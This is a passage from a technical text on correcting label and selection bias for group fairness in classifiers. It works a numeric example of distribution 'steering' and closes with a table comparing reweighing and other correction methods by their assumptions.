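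The nearest ideal distribution is not necessarily the true one. For example, suppose that half of each group is positive, and that test scores in both groups average 2 among positives and 0 among negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The right cut-off is 1, which finds 84% of positives. Assessors then record half of a₀'s positives as negative. A third of a₀'s recorded negatives are therefore truly positive, which raises the recorded negatives' average score to 0.67 and their standard deviation to 1.37.

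Suppose the developer first reweights a₀ so that positives again make up half of its total weight. An ordinary model trained on the weighted data would correctly place the cut-off at 1. If the developer instead fits normal distributions and steers a₀ to the nearest ideal distribution, its positives average 2.23 and its negatives 0.23, with a standard deviation of 1. The shape is right, but the whole group and the cut-off have moved up by 0.23. For real applicants from a₀, whose scores haven't moved, a cut-off of 1.23 gives a true positive rate of 78%, compared with 84% in a₁.

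Steering goes wrong here because the smallest change splits the correction between positives and negatives, although only the recorded negatives were distorted. Sharma and colleagues show that if the classifier is exactly fair on Q, its equal opportunity gap on the original data is at most √(8D), where D is the KL divergence. Once D reaches 1/8, the bound is at least 1 and so excludes no possible gap. The bound also covers only the gap on the original data, not the gap on the fair distribution.

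They suggest using the divergence to measure bias in the data, but it can miss a great deal. If half of a₀'s positives are missing and the labels are right, the test scores of positives and negatives are unchanged. After reweighing, the distribution is already ideal, so the remaining divergence is zero. And if a test really is less informative for one group, the fair distribution isn't ideal, so steering would distort correct data.

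### What each correction requires

The table lists the conditions under which each correction works. "Scores" means the correction can recover the true scores, and "decisions" means it can recover only the best classifier.

| Method | Outside knowledge required | Bias it corrects | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Fair base rates are equal, and the overall positive rate hasn't changed | Selection by group and label | Scores |
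| Reweighting to match a₁ | Fair base rates are equal, and a₁'s data are intact | Selection by group and label | Scores |
| Inverse selection probabilities | Chances of staying, by group and label | Selection by group and label | Scores |
| Benchmark weights | Features of the whole population, and no hidden reasons for selection | Selection by features | Error rates; the scores are already right |
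| Parity on an unlabelled sample | A representative sample, equal fair base rates and a sound average for a₁ | Selection by group and label | Scores |
| Label-bias reweighing | The fair positive rate, and that bias multiplies the odds | Labelling that is harsher on weak records | Scores |
| Corrected loss | Flip rates for each group | Random label flips within a group | Scores |
| Leaving out the group | WAE holds, and features don't reveal group | Mild label or selection bias | Decisions |
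| Steering | The fair distribution is the nearest ideal one | No specific bias | Scores, if the assumption holds |
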